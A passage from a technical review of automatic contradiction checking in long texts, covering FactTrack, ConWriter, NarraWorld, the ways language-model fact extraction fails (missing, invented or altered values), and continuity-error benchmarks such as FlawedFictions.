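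The same model also determines when an interval ends, but with a much higher threshold, 0.8 instead of about 0.24. Lyu and colleagues' argument that missing an update does little harm seems doubtful, because a fact that should have expired can clash with everything that follows. In one of their failure cases, a pet's owner laughs over old memories, and the system later flags the owner's tears at a farewell because it never ended the interval for the laughter.

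The "before" facts are often inferred too. In one outline, a character called Echo uncovers a conspiracy involving the government, and in a later event learns of the government's involvement. The model inferred that Echo didn't know about the involvement before the later event, which exposed a real contradiction. But no sentence in the outline says Echo didn't know, so the inferred fact has no source span, and a reviewer has to read the whole event to judge the flag.

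### FactTrack's results

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 90 outlines by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. Each outline had 39 events and about 2,500 words. They first asked people to mark the contradictions, but the annotators struggled and some used GPT-4 to do it. So they had GPT-4 rate flagged pairs of events from 1 to 5 instead, once given only the two events and once given the full outline. The rating covers repetition as well as contradiction.

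| Method | Pairs flagged | Average rating, two events | Average rating, full outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTrack with GPT-4, top 300 flags | 8,883 | 2.60 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4 reading the whole outline | 298 | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2, top 300 flags | 4,559 | 2.39 | 2.78 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2, 500 random flags | 4,559 | 1.84 | 2.05 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo reading the whole outline | 829 | 1.56 | 1.90 |
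| LLaMA2 comparing two events at a time | about 4,000 | 1.45 | 1.64 |
| Random pairs | – | 1.42 | 1.62 |

The small model clearly does better with FactTrack than without it. The comparison with GPT-4 is less convincing, because it compares FactTrack's 300 most confident flags with everything GPT-4 flagged. In total, FactTrack with GPT-4 flagged about 99 pairs per outline, while the team estimates that an outline contains three to five clear contradictions and several dozen partial ones. Someone reviewing all the flags would mostly see false alarms and borderline cases.

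Lyu and colleagues estimate that FactTrack has a precision of 41% and a recall of 27% for the top 300, compared with 15% and 10% for GPT-4 alone. They count ratings of 4 and 5 as real contradictions and assume there are five real contradictions per outline. These estimates rest on a table that conflicts with the main results. The detailed ratings for FactTrack with GPT-4 produce the two averages in reverse order, which suggests that someone swapped the labels in one of the tables. If the main table is right, FactTrack's precision would be about 27%. The detailed ratings for GPT-4 alone don't reproduce its averages either way, so the size of FactTrack's lead is uncertain.

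The paper's results don't support its claim that fact tracking is critical to performance. When the team treated every fact as valid by default, the average ratings fell only from 2.41 to 2.38 and from 2.39 to 2.36. In a separate test, replacing the small comparison model with GPT-4 raised the two-event rating from 1.84 to 2.21, so better comparison of the facts apparently matters more than tracking them. The Paris example does need intervals, but this experiment gives little idea of how much they help in practice.

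On ContraDoc, a separate set of documents for testing contradiction detection, FactTrack with GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 53% and a recall of 63%. When asked directly, the same model had a precision of 89% but a recall of only 6%. Whether 53% is a good precision depends on how many of the documents are contradictory. If half of them are, flagging documents at random would have a precision of about 50%.

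### How ConWriter checks each scene

FactTrack can give feedback while an outline is being written, but Lyu and colleagues tested it only on finished ones. ConWriter, Li and colleagues' story-writing system, checks every scene before the next one begins.

It keeps two kinds of memory. The fixed memory holds the premise, the rules of the story's world, character attributes, style and instructions, none of which should change. The changing memory holds past events, the current state of people and things, their relationships, times and unfinished business. These roughly match the fixed and event-driven attributes above, though the paper describes no separate rule for values like age.

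Before each scene, the system sets three kinds of condition. Suppose Clara is to give Tom a key at the station:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Required before the scene | Clara has the key |
| Required after the scene | Tom has the key |
| Forbidden | Clara still has the key at the end |

If the memory doesn't support the first condition, the scene can't go ahead as planned. Otherwise the language model writes a draft, and the system counts violations of the three conditions, along with broader problems with timeline, character, facts, common sense and style. It accepts the draft only if the count is zero.

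When a draft fails, the model rewrites only the offending sentences, and the system checks the scene again. A scene that still fails after a fixed number of attempts doesn't enter the story or the memory. ConWriter also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence, but uses this only to decide where to check more closely.

A person or a model has to read the prose to decide whether Tom has the key. Li and colleagues don't publish their prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the check is code and how much is a model's judgement.

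### ConWriter's results

At each minimum length, the models wrote stories from the same 20 prompts, and ConStory-Checker, a model judge, counted the errors. DOME, the rival in the table, is an earlier writing system that keeps its memory as a graph of facts with times, as *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024) explains. The figures are errors per 10,000 words, averaged over Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano:

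| Minimum length | Direct writing | DOME | ConWriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words | 0.411 | 0.560 | 0.056 |
| 6,000 words | 0.435 | 0.327 | 0.141 |
| 12,000 words | 0.357 | 0.369 | 0.174 |

ConWriter had the lowest average at every length, but its advantage over direct writing shrank from 86% to 51% as the stories grew.

With GPT-5 at 3,000 words, density fell 78%, from 0.314 to 0.068, but the published densities and word counts imply only two errors in 20 stories without ConWriter and one in 20 with it. ConWriter's stories were also longer, averaging 5,155 words rather than 3,296. Its one error was in a story of about 7,300 words, so it added less than half as much to the density as an error in a 3,200-word story would. If both methods made errors at the same rate per word, a result at least this favourable to ConWriter would occur about one time in three.

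The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash at the same length, where the figures imply a drop from roughly ten errors to one. ConWriter's stories were shorter here (3,643 words against 4,517), so longer stories can't explain the drop.

In other settings, ConWriter didn't help. GPT-5.4-nano made no errors at 3,000 words with or without it. Some individual tasks got worse. When GPT-5 wrote a story from a minimal plot, error density rose from 0 to 0.273 because of the one error just mentioned. At 6,000 and 12,000 words, GPT-5 often failed to fix the errors the checks reported, or fixed them but missed the required length. Li and colleagues therefore report no ConWriter results for GPT-5 at those lengths, so the published results omit settings where the method failed.

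They also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words. Density rose from 0.134 to 0.750 without the changing memory and to 0.684 without the structured checks. Both parts probably help, but the reduced versions wrote about twice as many words per story, so removing the parts may not account for the whole increase.

The checks use many additional tokens. On five prompts that asked the models to continue a story, ConWriter used 3 to 13 times as many tokens as direct writing.

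#### Was DOME a fair rival?

ConWriter had a lower error density than DOME in all nine combinations of model and length. DOME did worse than direct writing in four of them, which suggests that having a memory isn't enough. Wan and Chen also found that DOME did worse than direct writing at 10,000 words. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, their stricter judge counted 16.8 errors per 10,000 words for DOME and 9.3 for direct writing.

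But the two teams almost certainly ran different versions of DOME. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DOME made about 3,500 model calls per story in Wan and Chen's tests, mostly to maintain its graph of facts, and about 32 in Li and colleagues' ConWriter tests. Li and colleagues may have used a much simpler version. Their result is still evidence that ConWriter beats the version they ran, but it is weak evidence about graph memory in general.

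### What records prevent, and what they miss

Records kept during writing stop an early error from spreading to later scenes and also help a model avoid errors in the first place. In Wan and Chen's system, the model could correct earlier chapters but did so at most about twice per story on average, so the improvement came mainly from writing with the records in view. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 100,000 words, using records instead of a running summary reduced errors in appearance from 1.32 to 0.65 per 10,000 words, mix-ups of names from 0.75 to 0.19, and errors of duration only from 1.08 to 0.93. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern, with a clear fall in errors of duration and almost no change in appearance or names. If the records mostly describe people, that would explain DeepSeek's results but not Luna's.

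Their system overwrites a character's old state with the new one. That suits a writer, who mainly needs to know where Clara is now. A checker also needs the old state, because chapter 12 may refer to the winter she spent in Paris. NarraWorld, a memory system for fiction described in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), keeps the old state and the period during which it was valid.

It also separates what is true from what each character believes. In the paper's example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If Leo later looks in the drawer, the story is consistent, but a checker that records only the key's location might flag his mistake as a contradiction. The opposite case, in which Leo goes straight to the book, is easier to miss because the location is right. The error is that he couldn't have known it.

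When GPT-5 wrote stories using NarraWorld's records, a model judge found 0.185 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.200 when GPT-5 saw all the earlier text instead. Human readers found 0.095 and 0.096, respectively. When GPT-5 had only an outline, a summary and the previous passage, the model judge found 1.350. So good records can replace the full text, which is useful once a story no longer fits into the model's input, but they are hardly better than the text itself.

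All these systems depend on a correct record. Suppose Clara gives Tom the key in the station scene, but the model records that she still has it. If she unlocks a door with it two chapters later, the scene matches the record and passes the check, although it contradicts the story. If Tom unlocks the door instead, the system rejects a correct scene, and the "repair" may introduce a contradiction. More checks against the same record won't help in either case.

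A sensible precaution is to extract the records again from the finished story, preferably with a different model, and compare them with the ones kept during writing. If the new record places the key with Tom and the old one places it with Clara, someone can check the station scene to see which is right.

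## Where extraction fails

Most of a checker's mistakes come from extraction, because the code that adds and compares the extracted records does so correctly. Extraction can fail in at least seven ways. Some cause false alarms, which a reviewer can dismiss after reading the source spans. Others hide a contradiction, so the reviewer never sees a flag for it.

| Failure | Example from the archive report | Effect on the check |
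|---|---|---|
| Missed record | no record for "six weeks" on page 11 | the handover date conflicts with nothing |
| Malformed output | a row has one field too few | code discards the row or reads the wrong columns |
| Misread time order | cataloguing began during scanning, but the record puts it afterwards | a false conflict, or a missed one |
| Wrong link | "Berg" on page 14 leads to Anna instead of Tomas | a false conflict, or a missed one |
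| Lost context | the handover planned for 27 March becomes an actual event | a false conflict with 2 April |
| Invented value | the model fills in an end date | a false conflict, or a missed one |
| Altered value | the team of 9 becomes 11, so the teams add up to 30 | the contradiction disappears |

### Missed records

Models leave out more facts as the text gets longer. *ATOM* (2025), which describes a system for turning text into dated facts, joined paragraphs into longer and longer inputs and measured what share of the facts five models extracted. The share fell with length for four models. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4, kept finding plain statements but lost more of the records that needed a start and an end time. With chunks under 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), the share of plain statements extracted stayed above 80%.

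The details that a contradiction checker depends on are especially easy to lose. In tests on book-length texts, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that models recalled broad points better than details, and that being in the middle of the text reduced recall of details more than recall of broad points.

This seems to conflict with the satellite test records mentioned earlier, where splitting the text made two models miss more. But those models were filling in a form with 76 named fields, whereas the models in *ATOM* had to list every fact. Short chunks are probably better for open-ended extraction, and the whole text for a fixed list of fields. *Gavel* (2026) found that reading legal case files in chunks while updating a checklist recovered 28.2 percentage points more of the listed information than summaries by five leading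 models. This comparison is limited evidence for chunks, because summaries are supposed to leave things out.

The simplest sign of a missed record is a number or date in the text that no source span covers. Code can search for digits, month names and number words, then list those outside every span. A model or a person can go through the list.

This search will also miss things. In a small pilot by Zhyrko and colleagues, a legal professional reviewed their deadline tool on three immigration documents. All 18 extracted rows were correct, but six relevant dates were missing, and the tool's check for omissions caught only two. The others included dates with only a month and year, a date with a Dutch month name, and a second event on a date already in the list. A search for dates can't find such a second event because a span already covers the date. Finding it takes a second extraction of any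 other events on each date.

### Malformed output

In October 2026, Sakhawat and colleagues published the largest test of time extraction considered here. They gave five models the 360 narratives described earlier and asked them to label the relation between every pair of events as one of Allen's thirteen. The models had to answer with a grid that had one row and one column per event, so a passage with 17 events needed 17 rows of 17 symbols.

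Mistral Nemo produced usable answers for only 2.4% of the pairs. The others did better but still left large gaps:

| Model | Rows with the wrong number of symbols | Pairs answered, strict parser | Pairs answered, tolerant parser | Accuracy on answered pairs, strict parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 18.3% | 60.0% | 83.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.0% | 48.1% | 87.0% | 72.8% |
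| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 29.5% | 57.7% | 97.9% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 42.3% | 34.5% | 63.6% | 58.5% |

The strict parser rejected any row of the wrong length, since one extra symbol can shift every later answer into the wrong column. Most of DeepSeek's bad rows (77.5%) were off by exactly one symbol. Long passages accounted for most of the unanswered pairs. The 33 passages with more than 40 events contain 39.5% of all pairs, and DeepSeek answered only a third of those.

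The tolerant parser recovers the answers that don't depend on where the mistake is. Suppose the row for the first of four events should have four symbols, but the model writes five: `- < < < >`. Counting from the left gives `- < < <`, and counting from the right gives `< < < >`. The two readings agree on the second and third columns, so the parser keeps those and leaves the others blank. It then fills some blanks from elsewhere in the grid, since "B after A" also means "A before B".

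The rise from 60.0% to 83.6% is in the share of pairs answered, not in accuracy. For DeepSeek, the recovered answers were about as accurate as the rest (76.7%). For GPT-6 Luna, they were clearly less accurate, at 61.0% compared with 72.8%.

Malformed output is the easiest failure to detect, because code can count fields. Giving every value a named field prevents much of it, because a missing value then leaves a gap instead of shifting the values after it. The code should report each row it can't read and request it again, because silently dropping the row turns a formatting error into a missed record.

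Sakhawat and colleagues tested smaller, cheaper models with one prompt and one output format, and the whole experiment cost less than nine dollars. The strongest current models may well do much better, and the models they tested might too with named fields.

### Misread time order

Well-formed answers were also often wrong. DeepSeek, the best of the five, agreed with the answer key on 75.3% of the pairs it answered, while always choosing "before" would have scored 59.4% on the same pairs. Its accuracy fell from 82.3% in passages with 8 to 15 events to 68.6% in passages with more than 40, and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 80.3% to 58.7%. The number of events predicted the models' performance, but the number of words made no significant difference once the team controlled for the number of events. It may therefore help to ask about fewer events at a time, even if the model still reads the whole text.

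Overlaps were the hardest relations. No model reached an F1 score above 7% on them, and DeepSeek labelled about a quarter of one kind of overlap as "before". In a constraint graph, this mistake turns "cataloguing began while scanning was still going on" into "scanning ended before cataloguing began". That false constraint can then conflict with a correct date.

Flashbacks also caused errors. The prompt listed the events, usually in the order the passage mentioned them. DeepSeek was right over 90% of the time when only the list or only the narration reversed the true order, but its accuracy fell to 73.9% when both did, as in a typical flashback.

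A flag is suspect if its cycle depends on a provisional limit, because no wording in the text supports that limit. Asking both whether A came before B and whether B came before A exposes some other errors. Zhyrko and colleagues tested two models on 190 pairs of legal events and found that one model gave the same answer to both questions for 32% of the pairs and the other for 52%, although only one order could be true.

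Some of the disagreements with the answer key may come from errors in the key. The 32 human-made keys that no timeline could satisfy all contained the same mistake. The annotators had marked A as ending exactly when B begins, B as ending exactly when C begins, and A as also ending exactly when C begins, which can't all be true. Excluding these passages raised the scores slightly and didn't change the ranking. The team hasn't yet measured how often two annotators agree, so nobody knows what score a careful person would get.

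### Wrong links

If the extraction step picks the wrong event, the calculated deadline can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. Zhyrko and colleagues tested this on seven tribunal rulings about whether an employment claim was filed in time. They moved the date of the event that starts the time limit, usually a dismissal, one day at a time across the point where the correct verdict changes. This gave 61 versions of each case, 427 in total. A small model, gemma4:e4b, extracted the dates, and code calculated the deadline.

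The verdict was correct 98.3% of the time when the model had extracted the right starting date, but only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance, when it had extracted the wrong one. The 427 test items are nearly identical versions of seven cases, so they should be treated as evidence from seven cases. The same code produced both the verdicts and the answers they were checked against, so the test couldn't reveal a misreading of the law.

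A correct verdict can also come from a wrong link. In a separate test on the original judgments, 12 of the full system's 14 answers had the right verdict, but only 9 had the right number of days. In one answer, the extractor mistook an earlier grievance for the claim itself, and the verdict was right only by luck. A contradiction checker can likewise flag an inconsistent text for the wrong reason.

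Extraction can also get the links between quantities wrong. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking financial documents at the Canadian bank BMO. One example is a payslip with earnings of 1,625.00, 32.50 and 5.94, a subtotal of 1,663.44, and an adjustment of −38.44. The payslip correctly states the gross pay as 1,625.00. A model that treated the subtotal as another item and the adjustment as positive got 3,365.32, and reported an error that wasn't there.

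The size of the gap reveals this kind of mistake. A gap equal to one of the listed amounts suggests the code has counted a subtotal, and a gap of twice an amount suggests a wrong sign. Here the gap is 1,740.32, the subtotal plus twice the adjustment.

For dates, the best remedy is to let the system decline to answer. When the legal system found no candidates, or several with different dates, it gave a reason instead of a verdict. This happened in about a third of the 427 versions. On the versions that both it and the same model without code answered, it was right 90.2% of the time, and the model alone 61.2%. With refusals counted as errors, it scored 60.4% over all versions, slightly below the model's 64.6%. In a contradiction checker, a refusal is still useful because a reviewer can look at the candidates and choose.

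### Lost context

An extractor can record a character's lie, a plan or a dream as fact. Searching for the source span can't catch this error, because the words may appear in the text exactly as extracted. If one side of a flagged conflict contains a word like "would", "claimed" or "intended", or is in quotation marks, the extractor has probably made this error. But the sign may be far from the extracted passage. For example, if a dream begins on page 40, nothing on page 42 may show that the character is still asleep.

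The record's status and speaker fields are meant to prevent this, and the prompt has to include instructions for filling them in. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) uses a prompt that has the model label each event separately for each source. Events that are explicitly denied are labeled false, and events that "might" have happened are labeled possibly true. Future events and events that someone only reports are labeled unknown from the author's point of view. If the archive report says "Berg claimed that the scanners had arrived", the arrival is true according to Berg and unknown according to the narrator.

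A contradiction checker should label such events and keep them, although leaving them out is simpler and suits a list of disasters. A prompt in *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026), which extracts disasters from official reports, has the model reject forecasts, simulations, exercises and future scenarios unless they also describe a real event.

For fiction, *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* describes a memory system, NarraWorld, that stores hypothetical events separately until they happen in the story. It also records whether a character saw something, heard about it or worked it out. Marking where each dream or flashback begins and ends before extracting anything else would probably help, because every record from a dream could then be labelled as such, no matter where the word "dream" appears.

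Unreliable narrators are harder. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often predicted that another character would contradict the narrator when the passage contained no evidence of this. They also sometimes misclassified a narrator's self-contradiction as a contradiction by another character. If the only reason to dismiss a conflict is that a model has labelled the narrator unreliable, someone should read the passage.

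### Invented values

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) calls a value that appears nowhere in the source the strongest possible sign of invention, and notes that someone who reads only the answer can't tell the value is missing from the source. The remedy is the exact-span search described earlier.

A model can also fill a missing field with a real value from elsewhere in the document. Shu and colleagues give the example of a payslip that had an end date for the pay period but no start date. The model recorded the payment date, 14 October 2011, as the start date. A check that searched the whole document for that date would find it and accept the record. Checking for the value beside its label is safer, as *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* recommends for labels such as "Amount Due". In running text, the check can use a source span long enough to show what the value refers to.

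The LAVA prompts include instructions to leave missing fields empty and not to make up values, but even for rules that only required copying a value, 1% of the system's results contained unsupported content.

### Values altered until they agree

The most harmful failure occurs when the extractor changes a figure so that the sum matches the stated total. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with another total on a payslip. The five deductions are 1,427.28, 4,683.88, 344.28, 660.50 and 617.50, which add up to 7,733.44, but the payslip gives the total as 7,633.44. In the faulty output, 660.50 has become 560.50, so the deductions add up to the stated total and the system reports that the total is correct.

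The extractor can erase the contradiction that the check is supposed to find. The table is then complete and the arithmetic is right, so the check passes. This error is harder to notice than a missed record, which leaves a gap in the table.

Shu and colleagues measured how often results contained unsupported content on about 1,000 documents from mortgage applications. They compared LAVA, which preserves the layout of tables and has code do the arithmetic, with three simpler ways of prompting the same model:

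| Type of rule | Simpler methods | LAVA |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a value | 1–3% | 1% |
| Applying a condition | 4–10% | 3% |
| Several steps of logic | 30–33% | 18% |
| Plain arithmetic | 5–8% | 3% |
| Arithmetic with extra conditions | 15–30% | 5% |

These rates include every invented value, unsupported claim and wrong formula, not just forced sums. They also come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Even a 3% rate could be a problem for a contradiction checker, because it is a share of all results, and a sum that already works doesn't need to be forced. Suppose 5 in 100 payslips have a wrong total. A rate of 3 in 100 could then mean that the model erased none of these contradictions or three of the five, and the published figures don't show which is closer.

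Models also correct text when the task is only to copy it. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) describes a student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini silently corrected the error in one of three transcriptions. Telling the model not to correct anything stopped this in repeated runs on that page, though the paper warns that such corrections can't be ruled out completely. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found that a similar instruction reduced two small models' rewriting of deliberately damaged text by roughly 30–50%, but made them slightly less accurate on undamaged text.

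Such an instruction is worth including, but code should also check that every extracted number appears in the source span. This check would catch 560.50, which isn't in the payslip. In the archive report, it would miss the error if the extractor turned "teams of 8, 11 and 9 people" into 8, 11 and 11, because all of those values appear in the span. Code therefore has to compare the complete lists of numbers, including how often each occurs. Hiding the stated total before the model extracts the parts also helps, because the model can't adjust them to match a number that isn't in its input.

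#### Repairs that remove the evidence

Some systems remove conflicts on purpose. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a system for extracting facts from novels, checks new facts against rules about things like kinship. If a fact breaks a rule, the system has the model try the passage again, up to a fixed limit. *R²* (2025), which turns novels into screenplays, removes cycles from its graph of causes and effects. Both steps make sense if the novel is consistent and the extractor has made a mistake. But in a text that may contradict itself, the impossible relation or the cycle could be the error someone is looking for.

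*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* similarly checks whether the items on an invoice add up, and treats the result as evidence of extraction quality. This reasoning is circular for a contradiction checker, because it would lower confidence in a record that correctly copied a contradiction and raise confidence in one where the extractor had changed the numbers to make them add up.

LAVA has a second model review each formula and can request a new one up to twice. This is safe as long as the reviewer rejects only formulas that don't match the rule. If a difference from the stated total could also trigger a retry, LAVA would treat a correct calculation as wrong and request another. A contradiction checker may retry because a span is missing or a row is malformed, but never because two values disagree.

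### Why consistency is not correctness

The legal-deadline study, from August 2026, shows that a model's contradictions can disappear without its answers getting better. Zhyrko and colleagues asked models six questions about each of the seven cases, including the deadline, the date of the claim, the number of days it was late and whether it was in time. Some answers determine others, so the number of days late, for example, must equal the date of the claim minus the deadline.

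When OpenAI's gpt-5.4 answered each of the six questions in a separate request, its answers contradicted each other in four of the seven cases. Answering all six in one request eliminated the contradictions, but correct verdicts fell from five to four. With gemma4:e4b, the same change reduced contradictions from four of the five cases with a full set of readable answers to none of seven, and correct verdicts from four of six to two of seven.

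These seven cases show that a model can become perfectly consistent without becoming more accurate, perhaps because it fits its later answers to its earlier ones. They are far too few to conclude that a single request makes answers worse, and one verdict could easily change by chance.

The 360 narratives provide stronger evidence. DeepSeek almost never gave incompatible answers about the same pair of events (0.3% of pairs), and 87.6% of its complete timelines were logically possible, but it was still wrong on 24.7% of the pairs it answered. Sakhawat and colleagues then used a program to make each timeline consistent with as few changes as possible. For DeepSeek, this changed accuracy on the answered pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points. The program also filled in the missing pairs, which raised overall accuracy to 59.1%, but writing "before" for every missing pair raised it to 70.2%.

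Agreement between extracted records shouldn't count as evidence that they are correct. Asking separately for values that ought to match is more informative, because a difference between them points to a passage that someone should read.

### What a clean result can mean

If a checker finds no contradictions, the text may be consistent. The extractor may also have left out one or both sides of a conflict, or recorded conflicting details as if they agreed. The final report looks the same in all three cases, but the extracted records differ.

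The checker should first report how many checks ran. If the six weeks are missing from the archive report's records, the handover date test can't run and shouldn't be counted as passed. Code can then calculate what share of the numbers and dates in the text fall within the source spans, and compare every recorded value with its span.

A third test is to change one figure in a copy of the text so that it contradicts another, then rerun the whole procedure, including the extraction. For example, someone could correct the staff total in a copy of the archive report to 28, confirm that the check passes, and then change the team of 9 to a team of 7.

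| Explanation | Numbers and dates covered | Values compared with spans | After changing one figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent text | nearly all | all match | the checker flags the change |
| Thin extraction | many missing | those present match | no flag, and no record of the new figure |
| Smoothed conflict | nearly all | at least one differs | no flag, and the record has a figure that isn't in the copy |

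If the new figure is in the records but there is still no flag, the extractor has probably linked it to the wrong thing, or no check uses it. A model may also smooth one figure and copy the next accurately, so one successful change is little evidence about the other figures. Comparing each value with its span is a better safeguard against smoothing because code can do it for every record.

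## Continuity errors in long stories as a test

Measuring how many contradictions a checker misses requires knowing where they are. Researchers have mostly used stories to measure this. A story is the only source of facts about its characters, so checking whether chapter 9 conflicts with chapter 1 requires no outside research. Writers also tend to establish names, places and rules near the beginning and rely on them until the end, so a checker has to connect passages that are far apart.

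Outside knowledge can even mislead a checker. Chadalapaka, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Low-Shot Learning for Fictional Claim Verification* that a checker that applied the laws of physics to Harry Potter would flag most of the book.

### A formal definition

A continuity error is a statement in a story that conflicts with what the story has already established. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal version. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story f. A statement φ in F is a continuity error if the rest of the story implies that it is false:

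isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

F \ {φ} means every statement in F except φ, and ¬φ is the negation of φ. In the archive report, the handover date meets the definition because the start date and the six-week duration rule it out. But the start date and the duration each meet it too, so the formula doesn't determine which of the three statements is wrong.

It also fails if a story contains two unrelated contradictions. Removing any one statement still leaves a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so every statement in the story would count as an error. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem and consider it too harsh to treat a story as meaningless because of one slip.

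Some continuity errors depend on facts the story doesn't state. In *Citizen Kane*, Kane dies alone, yet reporters spend the film looking for the meaning of his last word, which nobody could have heard. A broader version of the definition therefore adds the reader's beliefs about the world, unless the story gives a reason to doubt them. This follows the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that readers may assume Sherlock Holmes's London has the same geography as the real one.

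The broader definition covers more than internal contradictions. In *Titanic*, Jack mentions fishing in Lake Wissota, an artificial lake created in 1917, five years after the ship sank. The film doesn't contradict itself, so only someone who knows the lake's history would notice the error. Ahuja and colleagues list this as a factual error, a separate type of plot hole, but their broader definition seems to include it.

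### Early attempts at detection

Aron Davids's *Identifying plot holes in narrative stories by simulating events* (2022) takes an approach close to the mechanical checks described above. According to Ahuja and colleagues, his method uses epistemic logic, the logic of who knows what, but it can't work on an ordinary story because it needs the events in a structured form. Language models can now attempt to convert a story's events into that form.

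Chadalapaka and colleagues trained small models to find planted errors. They took 2,000 stories from Reddit, chose a random sentence in each and reversed its verb by swapping in an antonym or adding "not". The models had to pick out the altered sentence. Their best F1 score was 0.195 with a graph of the people and things in the story, and 0.182 without it. Guessing would score 0.026. People scored 0.5, but they tried only ten stories.

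Negating a random sentence doesn't always create a contradiction. "It was not raining" conflicts with the rest of a story only if another part of the story depends on the rain. The method can also produce wording such as "she sang not", which a model could notice without following the plot. Since every story had an altered sentence, the test couldn't measure false alarms.

### Planting an error that matters

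Ahuja and colleagues designed a more careful procedure for their test set, FlawedFictions:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts and lists the facts about characters and setting in the first.
2. It rates from 1 to 4 how much each fact matters to the later acts. Only facts rated 2 or 3 go forward, because reversing a trivial fact changes nothing and reversing a central one makes the story nonsensical.
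3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
4. The original first act goes in front of the rewritten second and third acts, which now assume the opposite of what the opening establishes.
5. Filters remove stories where an act stayed the same or where there were more than five changes. GPT-4o then receives each remaining story with the changed lines marked, and has to confirm in at least four of five attempts that they cause a continuity error.
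6. At least three people check the proposed error, and the story stays only if most of them agree.

One of the resulting stories describes refugees on a road on a "late October afternoon", and later mentions morning mist and branches in bloom. Recording the season and time of day would expose this error. In another story, the first act praises Sir Launcelot's courtesy and his pleasure in other knights' fame, but a later line mentions his aloofness and pursuit of personal glory. A table of dates, amounts and places has no field for character traits, so it would miss this change. The change may not be an error, since many years pass in between and he could have changed.

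People accepted about 70% of the stories that reached them, which left 207. These stories and 207 unaltered originals make up a test set of 414 stories, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales, averaging 2,703 words.

### Results from 2025

For each story, a model had to decide whether it contained a continuity error. If it answered yes, it also had to quote the lines with the error and the earlier lines they contradict. The locating score in the table gives a point for passing an unaltered story, or for flagging an altered one and quoting at least one correct sentence from each set of lines. Without the quotes, a model could get a point for reporting a nonexistent error in a story that contains a different, real one. The prompts in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) also ask for both the lines with the error and the lines they contradict.

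| | Accuracy, short stories | Locating score, short stories | Accuracy, longer stories | Locating score, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| English students | 0.76 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
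| Comparing sentence pairs | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The best model matched the students on short stories, but the students read only 50 of them, so their score could easily be off by several points. On the longer stories, no model did much better than one that always answers "no error". We don't know how well people would have done on those.

On the short stories, the students and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The students had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.64, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.83. The students mostly overlooked details. The models misread them. They took a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted how many characters were still alive, misjudged how much time had passed, or treated magic in a fairy tale as an error. If the extraction was correct, code could count the characters and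 calculate the time passed, but it wouldn't help with recognizing the bluff.

The team showed people the errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported in unaltered stories, and the people agreed with 8 of the 37. It left the stories with those 8 errors out of the final scores. Anyone who uses published fiction as error-free text should therefore check a model's flags before counting them as false alarms.

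The same team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for errors in fairy tales and their summaries, with a second call to verify each finding. It flagged 31% of the original tales and 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate among the models that wrote summaries. In one tale, a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon appears to chase the prince while asleep. A summary can therefore create a contradiction by leaving out a sentence that explains how something changed.

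All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and there don't seem to be published FlawedFictions scores for models from 2026. The results are good evidence that the task was hard for those models, but they don't show how hard it is for current ones.

### Why comparing sentence pairs failed

The sentence-pair method used a small model trained to detect when one sentence contradicts another. It checked every ordered pair of sentences in a story, without context, and flagged the story if it classified any pair as contradictory. It flagged all the altered short stories, but its accuracy of 0.53 implies that it also flagged over nine in ten of the unaltered ones. The pair it scored as most likely to be contradictory was the right one in only 2% of the altered stories.

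Part of the problem is the number of comparisons. A story with 40 sentences has 40 × 39 = 1,560 ordered pairs. If the model wrongly flags only one pair in 200, and its mistakes are independent, it will raise about eight false alarms per story, and the chance of raising none is 0.995^1560, or about 1 in 2,500. An accuracy of 99.5% per comparison is therefore too low for a checker that compares every pair.

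The other part is missing context. "The dragon is asleep" and "the dragon is chasing the prince" contradict each other only if they describe the same dragon at the same time, and neither sentence contains that information. If a system extracts "the dragon is asleep" without recording when, its comparison lacks timing information, just as this baseline's did.

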